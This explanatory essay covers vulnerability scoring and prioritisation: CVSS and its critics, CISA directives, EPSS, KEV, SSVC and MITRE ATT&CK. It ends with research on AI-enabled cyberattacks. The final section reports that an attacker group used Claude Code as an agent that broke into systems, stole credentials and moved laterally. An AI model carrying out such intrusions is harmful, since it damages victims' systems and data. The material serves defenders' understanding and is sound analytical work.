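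In December 2018, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, including Jonathan Spring and Art Manion, criticized this approach in *Towards Improving CVSS*. Wunder and colleagues quote them as objecting that the formula was not "empirically or theoretically justified". Manion had himself served on NIAC's study group and then in FIRST's. In TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, he admits that the group had not recorded its reasoning well even for its own members.

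The answers to CVSS questions are rankings, so Manion compares the arithmetic to adding "fastest + fastest". High complexity is harder for an attacker than low complexity, but the definitions don't specify how much harder, so multiplying by 0.44 instead of 0.77 is a choice that needs justification. A single score also hides the answers behind it, because there are 2,592 possible sets of answers and only 101 possible scores.

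Mell and Spring later tested whether the equation matched expert opinion. They took 66 sets of answers, which together covered 90 percent of the flaws in the NVD, and had twelve members of FIRST's group compare them in pairs. They then used a voting procedure to combine the twelve rankings into one. The official scores differed from the closest set of scores that fitted this ranking by 0.13 points on average and by no more than 0.40. Mell and colleagues conclude that people can safely use the equation without understanding how it works.

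The test is good evidence that the numbers are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are right, because it compared CVSS with the opinions of the experts who maintain it. Nobody checked those opinions against the harm the flaws had caused. The experts also knew the existing scores, which may have influenced what they considered severe.

### When analysts disagree with themselves

However good its equation, CVSS produces consistent scores only if people answer its questions consistently. In a study of version 2 with 384 participants, 38 percent of their ratings fell into a different severity band from the NVD's. Wunder and colleagues later looked for the causes of inconsistent scoring in version 3.1. In the winter of 2020–21, they surveyed 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience. They randomly split the users into two groups, and each person scored four of eight real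 flaws.

The participants disagreed about basic facts. For an Adobe Acrobat flaw that involved opening a malicious file, about 60 percent classed the attack as local and 40 percent as coming from the network. For a kind of cross-site scripting in which the malicious code sits on a web page, 58 percent said the attack needed a user to do something. That is the official answer, because the victim has to visit the page. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on Scope for every flaw where the researchers examined it. One participant compared asking ten people about Scope to "10 coin tosses".

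These disagreements matter because of what the equation does with them. Suppose a cross-site scripting flaw causes low losses of confidentiality and integrity, and everyone agrees on everything except Scope and user interaction. The formula then gives four different scores:

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| User has to do something | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| User does not have to do anything | 6.5 | 7.2 |

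Three of these scores are Medium and one is High. With a cutoff of 7, whether a company acted on the flaw would depend on which analyst had scored it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, along with two new ones. Sixty-eight percent changed their severity rating for at least one of the two original flaws, and 43 percent of the individual ratings changed. Some of these ratings were for borderline cases, such as a server that reveals its version number, which many analysts would not call a vulnerability. Without those cases, 25 of 59 ratings changed, or 42 percent.

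The study probably overstates how inconsistent CVSS is in general. The researchers chose questions that experienced analysts had called troublesome, and the participants were volunteers, many recruited through mailing lists and Reddit. But the vulnerabilities were of common types, and years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how well people did. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, though about 30 percent of participants had never read them. One participant admitted to choosing an answer arbitrarily to get a low score.

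Most participants kept faith in CVSS all the same. Eighty-five percent thought scores were inconsistent, and 80 percent still found the system useful.

### FIRST's distinction between severity and risk

FIRST answers many of its critics by pointing out that CVSS measures severity, not risk. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what the victim would lose. A severe flaw in a program is no risk to a company that does not run it. On this view, the fault lies with people who take the base score and skip the other stages. Bruce (2019), an Intel security employee, gave much the same reply to the Carnegie Mellon paper in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, calling the misuse a "vulnerability management 101 problem".

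The distinction between severity and risk is sound, but the people who launched CVSS did not keep to it. NIAC promised a score for "the overall severity and risk" of a vulnerability, and Cisco and FIRST referred to "the overall risk presented by a vulnerability" in their 2005 announcement. They meant the full three-stage score, which comes closer to measuring risk than the base score does. The base score spread instead, because vendors and the NVD could publish it without knowing anything about its readers.

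Leaving out the later stages makes flaws look more severe, because the base score assumes a technical worst case and the other stages mostly lower it. Manion shows this in version 2 scores that CERT/CC had calculated in full. Forty-seven percent of the base scores were High, compared with 8 percent of the environmental scores, and the share of Low scores rose from 8 to 62 percent. Only 55 percent of the people Wunder and colleagues surveyed used either optional stage at work.

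In *Time to Change the CVSS?*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) also objected that CVSS ignored context and danger to human life, such as from a flaw in a medical device. FIRST had heard similar concerns from its users. Darius Wiles, who co-chaired the CVSS group, said in The Daily Swig's *Behind the scenes at the world’s most popular security vulnerability scoring system* (2019) that the healthcare and industrial control sectors wanted CVSS to account for physical harm.

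### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0, which FIRST released on November 1, 2023, addresses several of these complaints. It replaces Scope with separate metrics for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. It also distinguishes passive user actions, such as visiting a page, from active ones, such as dismissing a warning. This settles the argument over cross-site scripting by adding a middle option to what had been a yes-or-no choice.

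The new version also replaces the old equation with a table of scores. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible sets of answers into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups. The table gives each group a score, with small adjustments for differences within the group. The flaw that scored 9.8 in version 3.1 now scores 9.3. The scores come more directly from expert judgment than before, so they depend even more clearly on who the experts are.

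Version 4.0 also gives the base score its own name, CVSS-B, so readers can tell when someone has skipped the other stages. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification replaces the temporal stage with a simpler one about threats and adds supplemental questions, including one about human safety. The answers do not affect the score, so an organization that wants the score to rise when lives are in danger has to record that danger in the environmental stage. Many organizations do not use that stage.

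It is hard to tell how far version 4.0 has spread. The NVD began to support it in 2024, and some software makers publish version 4.0 scores, but many flaws have both scores or only a version 3.1 score. Earlier version changes suggest that version 3.1 will stay in use for some time. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 13 percent of participants still used version 2 in their daily work more than five years after version 3 came out. Many organizations used several versions at once because their customers asked for different ones.

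### Whom the design suited

CVSS suited scanner makers best. A scanner may find thousands of flaws on a network, and its maker has to rank them without knowing which machines matter to the customer. The base score rates flaws without that information. Qualys and Internet Security Systems helped design CVSS and were among the first to adopt it. In 2017, Manion still counted scanner companies among the main developers of CVSS, along with large software vendors and vulnerability databases.

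A common score took away some of software vendors' control over how serious their flaws appeared, which may be why Microsoft preferred its own labels. But a vendor that scores its own product does not always want a low score. Manion told TechTarget that a vendor that wants customers to install a fix quickly does not want them to overlook the flaw because of a low score.

CVSS gave defenders a free severity score that they could compare across products, which they had not had before 2005. But they had to adapt the score to their own needs. This was hardest on hospitals, factories and others for whom an outage may be worse than a data leak, because the base score weights the two equally.

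Critics have had trouble naming a better system that NIAC could have chosen in 2004. Tools that predict which flaws attackers will use, or that recommend an action instead of a score, came much later. Romanosky, one of CVSS's original authors, told CyberScoop that in 25 or 30 years he had "yet to see anyone" produce something better. The strongest candidate may be the full three-stage score in NIAC's own report. But someone who knows the organization has to work out that score for each flaw, while an analyst at the NVD can produce a base score once for everybody. Respondents to Wunder's survey typically spent five minutes on a CVSS assessment. At that rate, assessing the new CVE records of 2026 would take more than 8,000 hours. An organization that runs only a small part of the affected software would have fewer flaws to assess, but it would have to reassess them whenever its network changed.

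## CVSS scores in binding rules, and their removal from US policy

The payment card industry made CVSS a pass mark by writing the base score into its security rules. Merchants that take card payments over the internet generally need an approved company to scan their public-facing systems at least once every three months. A system normally fails the scan if it has a flaw with a base score of 4.0 or more. The Medium band starts at 4.0, so a system with flaws can normally pass only if they are all rated Low.

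The card industry made some exceptions to the score. A flaw that can only knock a system offline does not cause a scan to fail, whatever its score, while some other kinds of flaw cause an automatic failure. One of these is SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to a website's database. Card companies presumably worry much more about stolen card numbers than about outages.

The US government was also an early user of CVSS. Federal buyers required certain security products to follow a NIST protocol that recommended base scores for deciding which flaws to fix first, according to *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013). Deadlines came later, through binding operational directives, which are compulsory orders to civilian federal agencies. One issued in May 2015 gave agencies 30 days to fix critical vulnerabilities on systems reachable from the internet.

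CISA's *BOD 19-02*, issued on April 29, 2019, replaced it with two deadlines for internet-facing systems:

- Critical vulnerabilities (9.0 to 10.0 in CVSS version 3): 15 calendar days from detection.
- High vulnerabilities (7.0 to 8.9): 30 calendar days from detection.

CISA scanned the agencies' systems from outside and looked up each flaw's rating in the NVD. An agency that missed a deadline had three working days to return a plan explaining the delay and giving a new date.

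Agencies now had 15 days to fix a flaw scored 9.0 but 30 days to fix one scored 8.9. One disputed answer in the scoring, such as whether a user has to do something for the attack to work, could therefore double the time allowed. CISA later described the base score as "insufficient to drive prioritization" and encouraged agencies to apply the environmental stage as well, but the deadlines still followed the NVD's rating.

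### Whether high scores predict attacks

Researchers had found problems with this use of CVSS well before 2019. Allodi and Massacci (2012), in *A preliminary analysis of vulnerability scores for attacks in wild*, compared CVSS scores with records of real attacks from the security company Symantec, and examined flaws used in exploit kits, the ready-made attack tools that criminals sell. Medium and high scores significantly predicted attacks only for the flaws in these kits. In every dataset, the scores flagged many flaws that nobody seemed to be attacking.

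In 2014 Allodi and Massacci published a case-control study that compared the CVSS scores of software flaws attackers had used with the scores of similar flaws they had not used. Medical researchers used the same design in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer, comparing how many lung cancer patients had smoked with how many similar people without the disease had.

They concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than picking flaws at random. Publicly available exploit code was a better warning sign, and an exploit for sale on the black market was better still. Symantec's data covered only attacks on targets it monitored, so some flaws in the comparison group may have been exploited elsewhere.

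Dark Reading covered the work in *Vulnerability Severity Scores Make For Poor Patching Priority, Researchers Find* ahead of a talk at Black Hat, one of the security industry's main conferences.

### Three alternatives to a severity score

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its inventors, including Sasha Romanosky, who co-wrote the original CVSS, introduced it in 2019, and FIRST now runs both systems. EPSS uses a machine-learning model trained on past attacks and updates its estimates every day. The model's inputs include the answers to the CVSS questions and information such as the age of the flaw, the maker of the software and whether exploit code is public.

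FIRST compared the two systems using scores from October 1, 2023. Of about 139,000 flaws with a version 3 CVSS score, attackers tried to exploit about 3,850, or 2.8 percent, over the next 30 days.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Share of those flaws that were attacked | Share of all attacked flaws that the rule caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | About 80,000 | 4% | 82% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | About 3,700 | 65% | 63% |

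Choosing flaws at random would have found an attacked one 2.8 percent of the time, so the CVSS rule did only slightly better than chance. The EPSS rule meant fixing less than a twentieth as many flaws, but it missed about 1,400 attacked ones, twice as many as the CVSS rule. An organization that wants to miss fewer can lower the cutoff and fix more flaws. FIRST ran this test itself and judged EPSS on the same kind of attack data the model was trained on.

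The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have targeted. CISA created it in 2021 through *BOD 22-01*. To enter the catalogue, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as a vendor update. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its identifier dated from before 2021. They had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that there was no penalty for missing a deadline.

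CISA justified the KEV catalogue with figures similar to those of the academic critics. Attackers had publicly exploited less than 4 percent of all known flaws, but they used 42 percent of those on the day of disclosure and half within two days. Even a prompt KEV entry therefore comes too late for the first victims. CISA also warned that attackers chain flaws together, using a low-rated one to get into a network and others to gain more control.

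Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) came from the same institute at Carnegie Mellon whose researchers had criticized the CVSS formula. It replaces the score with a decision tree, and software makers and their customers can use different trees because they have different decisions to make. CISA (2022) released a version for its own use and for other organizations. An analyst answers questions about five things:

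- whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, or has at least published an exploit
- whether attackers can automate the attack
- whether the flaw gives them partial or total control
- how much the organization's essential work depends on the affected system
- how much harm an attack could do to the public

The answers lead to one of four actions, as the security company Nuspire explains. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner and telling supervisors. "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible, with the organization's leaders involved in the response.

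Log4Shell ranks near the top in all three systems. In 2025, its EPSS probability of exploitation was about 94 percent. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue on December 10, 2021, the day its CVE record came out, and gave agencies until December 24 to fix it. For CISA's SSVC tree, the relevant facts are that attackers are exploiting the flaw, can automate the exploit, and gain total control from it. The result is Act if the affected system has medium or high importance to the organization or the public, and Attend if its importance is low.

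SSVC takes more work because that last step requires someone who knows the organization to judge how much a particular server matters, whereas anyone can look up Log4Shell's EPSS probability or KEV entry.

### The directive of June 10, 2026

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) combines the KEV catalogue with a simplified form of SSVC. It revoked both BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01, though the KEV catalogue itself continues. Four yes-or-no variables now set the deadline for each flaw on each system:

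- Asset exposure: can untrusted outsiders reach the system over a public network?
- KEV status: is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Exploit automation: can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit the flaw?
- Technical impact: would the attacker gain total control, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE identifier, so an agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. This avoids SSVC's harder questions about how important each system is, but a flaw in a payroll server now has the same deadline as one in an unimportant system.

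CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all sixteen combinations. "Upgrade" here means the agency can wait until the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. "Check" means it must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
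|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Upgrade | Upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check |

A flaw with any three yes answers, counting total control as a yes, gets a three-day deadline. KEV status has the most influence. A listed flaw never gets more than 14 days, and a new listing always shortens the deadline or adds a check. Technical impact, the variable closest to what CVSS measures, has the least influence. If total control is the only yes, the agency can leave the flaw until the next upgrade.

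The new rule is stricter than BOD 19-02 for the worst flaws and looser for some others. Agencies used to have 15 days to fix a 9.8-rated flaw on a public server, and now have three if attackers can automate the exploit and gain total control. The deadline for a High-rated flaw on a public server goes from 30 days to 60 if the flaw is outside the catalogue, gives attackers only partial control and is hard to exploit automatically.

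CISA briefly mentions AI in its reasoning, arguing that attackers' use of it "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" once a fix is out. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that CISA also cited AI's effect on the number of flaws people find. Faster attacks are a reason for the table's three-day deadline, and a larger number of flaws is a reason to let agencies postpone fixing the less dangerous ones.

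AI was probably not the main cause of the change, but it seems to have made an existing argument more urgent. CISA wrote in 2019 that the time between discovery and exploitation was shrinking, and the KEV catalogue predates the AI models that are now finding large numbers of flaws.

AI could still change how CISA's table works in practice. A flaw that once needed a skilled person at some step may become automatable when an AI agent can do that step. FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for federal use, tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise (FedRAMP, 2026). If CISA made the same assumption, only the table's two right-hand columns would apply, and no fix could wait for the next upgrade.

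### Early doubts about the new rule

CISA gave agencies 180 days to prepare, so the new deadlines bind them from December 7, 2026. There is no record yet of how well they work, but a case from October gives some indication. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, could let attackers run code on a server without logging in. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA added them to the KEV catalogue on Monday, October 26, and ordered agencies to fix them by Thursday. When asked what attacks it had seen, CISA pointed to its rule that "active exploitation" includes failed attempts.

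A KEV listing does not show that anyone has been harmed, because an attempted exploit can be enough to qualify. This is sensible for a warning system, since an attempt shows that somebody wants to use the flaw, but it makes the catalogue less of a record of damage than its name suggests. CISA also has some discretion over the variable that most influences deadlines.

The table also rates one flaw at a time, so it doesn't account for attackers combining them. Securin, a security company, gives the example of one flaw in an exposed IBM web server and another in Windows software inside the network. Neither is in the KEV catalogue, and an agency could put off fixing either one. An attacker on the internet could use the two together to take control of the internal network. CISA made the same criticism of CVSS in 2021, and its own replacement still has this problem.

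Practitioners quoted in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) mostly liked the aim but worried about the execution. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs asked who would make sure agencies assessed risk properly instead of ticking boxes, given the cuts to CISA's budget and staff. CISA also has to answer three questions about each of the year's roughly 100,000 new CVE records. The NVD fell behind with far fewer records, though yes-or-no answers should take less time than full CVSS assessments.

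### Whether CVSS is dead

Security Boulevard's *CVSS Is Officially Dead* (2026) says the directive marks the first time a government has formally retired CVSS as the basis for deciding what to fix. That is a fair description for US civilian agencies, which no longer have to use the score to set priorities. The directive does not cover the US military and intelligence systems that earlier directives also excluded, and it does not bind private companies.

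The new approach is spreading through federal purchasing. The directive binds contractors only if their contracts require it, but agencies must check whether those contracts need changes. FedRAMP had planned to make its own new rules for cloud providers mandatory in June 2027, but after the directive it moved the date up to December 7, 2026. Providers that still do not comply after March 7, 2027, will lose their certification.

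Elsewhere, organizations still have reasons to use the old cutoffs. The payment card industry's pass mark does not depend on CISA. In the United Kingdom, the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate has required companies to install a fix within 14 days if the flaw has a CVSS version 3 score of 7 or more, or if the vendor calls it critical or high risk. A company that sells to both the US and UK governments may therefore have to sort the same flaws in two ways.

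CVSS also remains the usual way to tell people how bad a flaw is. More than four months after the directive, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) described the PHP flaws as critical, with ratings of 9.2 out of 10. CISA's own data project, Vulnrichment, began by adding CVSS information to some of the higher-risk flaws it assessed, according to the scanner maker Qualys (2024).

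Two of the directive's four variables also overlap with CVSS. If attackers can reach a flaw over any network, with low complexity, no account and no action by a user, they can probably automate the exploit. High losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability usually mean that the attacker gains total control. CVSS version 4.0 has an optional question about automation. But CVSS cannot show whether an agency's server is exposed, and the base score does not reflect whether anyone has attacked the flaw.

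The overlap is only rough. A flaw that lets an outsider read every file on a public server but not change anything scores 7.5 in CVSS version 3.1, which meant a 30-day deadline under BOD 19-02. SSVC counts the disclosure of all information on a system as total impact, so if attackers can automate the exploit, the agency now has three days. CVSS takes points off because the attacker cannot alter data or cause an outage, but the new table does not.

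### Thirteen years from criticism to repeal

Allodi and Massacci tested CVSS against real attacks in 2012 and criticized the US government's use of it in a second paper in January 2013. BOD 26-04 came thirteen years and five months after that second paper. In between, the government made the score more important with BOD 19-02, which came more than six years after the criticism began and only four months after the Carnegie Mellon researchers published their own.

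Calling the whole period a mistake would be too harsh. Liebowitz and Margolis would ask whether a better option was available, and in 2013 there was no public government catalogue of exploited flaws, no EPSS and no SSVC. BOD 19-02 was also more sensible than a plain CVSS cutoff because it covered only systems reachable from the internet, so it already took account of exposure, one of the four variables in the new directive.

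The case that keeping the CVSS deadlines was a mistake is stronger after 2021. By then CISA had its own catalogue of known exploited flaws and had written that those flaws should come first, yet it kept the CVSS deadlines for more than four years. Agencies had to meet the catalogue's deadlines as well as the CVSS ones, so they spent some of their time on highly rated flaws that nobody was attacking. CISA said it kept CVSS in use because it helped with "machine-to-machine communication and large-scale automation", meaning that existing tools already relied on it.

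## MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attacker behaviour

CVE, CWE and CVSS deal with flaws, but an attacker who cannot use one flaw can often find another. The defense contractor Lockheed Martin saw this in March 2009. On March 3, five people received an email that seemed to come from a professional society for aerospace engineers. The attached PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe's software that already had a CVE identifier but would not have a patch for another week. A similar email came the next day. A third, on March 23, had the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup" and carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a zero-day.

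Nobody could have patched the PowerPoint flaw, but Lockheed's security team stopped the attack because it recognized two things the attackers had reused. The file contained the same backdoor as the first two, and the email came through an internet address the attackers had used on March 4.

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) uses a case study to argue that defenders should study how attackers work as well as which flaws they exploit. It introduced what is now called the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into seven phases.

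### From the kill chain to ATT&CK

The name comes from US military targeting doctrine, in which forces find, fix, track, target and engage an enemy and then assess the result. The doctrine calls this a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins and colleagues applied the same reasoning to computer intrusions, arguing that a defender can stop an intruder by blocking any one phase. They also argued that intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep costs down, and that each reuse gives defenders another chance to recognize them.

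The kill chain has little detail about what happens after a break-in. Its last phase, "actions on objectives", covers everything from exploring the network to stealing data. In 2010 MITRE, the nonprofit that runs CVE with US government money, set aside a live section of its corporate network to study this part of an attack in a research project called FMX. One team imitated real intruders who had already got in, and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed a list of what real intruders do, the first to plan its attacks and the second to measure its progress.

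That list became ATT&CK, short for Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge. MITRE's design paper, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), dates the first version to September 2013. That version dealt mainly with Windows networks. MITRE published the catalogue in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By October 2026, the part on company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

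A tactic is an attacker's goal during an intrusion, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific way. For example, the tactic Credential Access includes the technique OS Credential Dumping, copying login details out of the operating system. One of its sub-techniques, LSASS Memory, is copying them from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins.

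The table below roughly maps the first Lockheed email onto the two models, using the names in ATT&CK version 18. Lockheed stopped the attack, so the later rows describe what the attackers built the attachment to do.

| Kill chain phase | What happened | ATT&CK tactic: technique (sub-technique) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attackers copied a real form from the society's website | Reconnaissance: Search Open Websites/Domains |
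| Weaponization | They hid an encrypted installer in the PDF | Defense Evasion: Obfuscated Files or Information (Encrypted/Encoded File) |
| Delivery | They emailed it to five people | Initial Access: Phishing (Spearphishing Attachment) |
| Exploitation | Opening the PDF would set off the Adobe exploit | Execution: Exploitation for Client Execution |
| Installation | The installer would put a backdoor named "IEUpd" in the Internet Explorer folder | Defense Evasion: Masquerading (Match Legitimate Resource Name or Location) |
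| Command and control | The backdoor would contact the attackers' server through ordinary web requests | Command and Control: Application Layer Protocol (Web Protocols) |
| Actions on objectives | None | None |

Unlike the kill chain, which sorts actions by when they happen, ATT&CK sorts them by purpose. Defense Evasion therefore appears twice in the table, and one ATT&CK technique can belong to several tactics.

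### What gets into the catalogue

MITRE bases ATT&CK mainly on public reports about groups suspected of long, targeted intrusions. Its analysts accept security companies' blogs, conference talks and social media posts from reliable people, but not leaked or classified information. They can also add a technique that researchers have published but nobody has reported in a real attack, if attackers seem likely to adopt it.

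A behavior also has to be distinct enough from existing entries, which depends partly on whether defenders would detect or prevent it differently. Strom and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, a common way to attack websites that has no ATT&CK entry of its own. MITRE treats it as one way to exploit a public-facing application, because defenders detect and prevent its many forms in much the same way. Process injection, which hides malicious code inside a legitimate running program, does have its own entry. Strom and colleagues call the whole process of deciding what gets an entry "as much of an art as it is a science".

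These rules make ATT&CK a better record of what attackers can do than of what they usually do. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that victims never publicly report the vast majority of incidents they discover, and that fewer reports cover Mac and Linux than Windows. The early tactics also suited espionage, since they led up to the theft of information. MITRE added a tactic for destroying data or disrupting systems only in 2019, two years after the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks did both around the world. To find out which techniques attackers actually use, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which is part of MITRE, has started collecting anonymous reports of detections.

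### Labels in security products

ATT&CK was free, and because it has no weights or scores, vendors and their customers could use it without agreeing on how dangerous each technique was. Makers of security software began to label their alerts with ATT&CK techniques. Virkud, Inam and colleagues note in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* that the catalogue became part of both the design and the marketing of such products.

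Those labels mean more work for users when MITRE changes its categories. In April 2026, MITRE split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* shows customers of the company's security software how to find and relabel the rules they wrote themselves. The software no longer lets them choose the old categories when they create or edit a rule. Anyone who counts attacks by tactic now also has records that use different categories before and after the split.

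Still, MITRE made the change. It owns the catalogue and regularly releases new versions, so it does not need every vendor's consent. Outdated labels also do less harm than changing CVE's rule of one record per flaw would, because a wrongly labeled alert can still warn someone.

### Large vendors leave MITRE's tests

In 2019 MITRE began testing security products against simulated attacks. Each year its staff choose real attackers, imitate their techniques and record what each product detects. The 2024 round included 31 techniques used by the LockBit ransomware group. MITRE doesn't rank the products, but vendors advertise their results.

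Techzine counts 30 participants in MITRE's evaluations in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks left before the 2025 round. Microsoft had advertised its results as recently as December 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

All three companies gave similar reasons. Selvaraj (2025) wrote in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that Microsoft wanted to focus its resources on its own security program and new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks also said they had other priorities for their engineers.

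Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that taking part was a lot of work and that MITRE may have made the test too hard. In 2024 MITRE had started recording how many alerts each product produced, and the 2025 round included the test's first attack on cloud systems. MITRE had also stopped running a forum where vendors helped set the test's goals, and Clancy planned to revive it for 2026. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at the vendor CrowdStrike, said the tests had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity instead of better security.

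The companies may have been sincere about their priorities, but they also had little to gain from a harder test. Palo Alto Networks already advertised detecting 100 percent of techniques in the previous two rounds, so it could only match that result or do worse. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned that a vendor claiming 100 percent was probably showing selected results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a competition.

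Unlike the NVD's scoring of flaws, MITRE's evaluations are voluntary. Vendors could leave the test and keep the ATT&CK labels in their products.

### Why coverage is a poor measure of protection

Security teams often color in the ATT&CK techniques that their tools can detect and call the colored share their coverage. Strom and colleagues warned against treating full coverage as a goal. Their example is ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings. Intruders use it to learn about a network, but technicians use it all the time, so an alert for every use would be a nuisance. A rule that detects only ipconfig would also miss an intruder who got the same information through another command.

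Suppose an intrusion involves ten techniques, an attacker can perform each in five equally likely ways, and a product has one rule per technique that catches one of the five. The product covers 100 percent of the techniques but has a 20 percent chance of catching any particular step. If the attacker chooses at random, the chance of catching at least one step is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent, which supports the kill chain's argument that one success can be enough for the defender. If the attacker tests each step against a copy of the product beforehand, that chance could fall to zero, while coverage would still be 100 percent.

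MITRE's own staff have made a similar point. A case study of 144 detection rules in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* found that the rules' ATT&CK labels alone were not enough to judge the depth or quality of detection.

### Google DeepMind's attack chains

AI companies have since borrowed both models to study how attackers use AI. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that most tests of AI measure isolated skills, such as exploiting a flaw, and don't help defenders predict where to expect trouble. It proposes measuring how far AI lowers the cost of each phase of the kill chain.

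To choose attacks for the basket, they analyzed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, and settled on seven kinds: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, SQL injection, zero-day attacks and cross-site scripting. They then used attack records and expert interviews to find the phases that had required the most time, skill or money from attackers.

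That list uses the older vocabulary of computer security. SQL injection and cross-site scripting are types of flaw from CWE, phishing is an ATT&CK technique, and a "zero-day" is a flaw the software maker doesn't know about. The categories overlap, since an attacker can use a phishing email to deliver malware that exploits a zero-day, as Lockheed's attackers tried to do.

The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges. In each one, the model had 30 turns, with one command per turn, to find a hidden piece of text. It solved 11:

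- both of the 2 basic challenges
- 4 of the 8 easy ones
- 4 of the 28 medium ones
- 1 of the 12 hard ones

The model succeeded most often at avoiding detection and identification (40 percent), followed by developing malware (30 percent), reconnaissance (11 percent) and exploiting vulnerabilities (6 percent). Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that other tests had included too little on evasion and on keeping access to a network.

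The low scores are now only of historical interest, because a year later Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview model as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The breakdown by skill was also unreliable, because there were so few challenges that one more success could noticeably change a rate. Although the framework was about costs, the published results were mostly success rates, which did not show how much time or money the model would save a real attacker.

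### Anthropic's banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) instead used evidence of what attackers had asked Anthropic's models to do. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to analyze. They summarized each account's actions and matched them to ATT&CK version 18, which produced 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics in that version.

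Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100. The attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection counted for up to 35 points, how much the model could help and through which interface for up to 35, and the actual or potential harm for up to 30. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, though the researchers say better detection may explain part of the increase.

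Most attackers wanted help with preparation. Sixty-nine percent used the models to develop tools, mainly malware, and 65 percent used them to disguise files or code. If AI makes new tools easy enough to make, it could weaken the kill chain's assumption that attackers have to reuse their tools. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used the models for lateral movement, spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

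Security analysts often judge attackers by their technical skill and by how many techniques they use, but both were weak predictors of Anthropic's risk score. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, excluding the points for skill itself. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Each accounts for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation in risk.

The clearest example is a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, whose spying campaign the company disclosed in November 2025. The group scored the full 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. It stood out because it had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to hacking tools and let the agent carry out much of the operation. Claude Code broke in through a web server, collected login keys, used them to move through the victim's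 cloud systems and chose many of its own next steps. A person directed the final download of the stolen data.

That case is good evidence that counting an attacker's techniques can miss what makes an attack dangerous. The correlations are weaker evidence, because the risk score is Anthropic's own judgment rather than a record of damage, and Claude graded the attackers' skill. The score also gives heavy weight to activities such as lateral movement, so the finding that these distinguish high-risk accounts may partly result from that weighting. The sample included only banned accounts, and leaving out harmless beginners narrows the range of skill, which tends to make correlations smaller.

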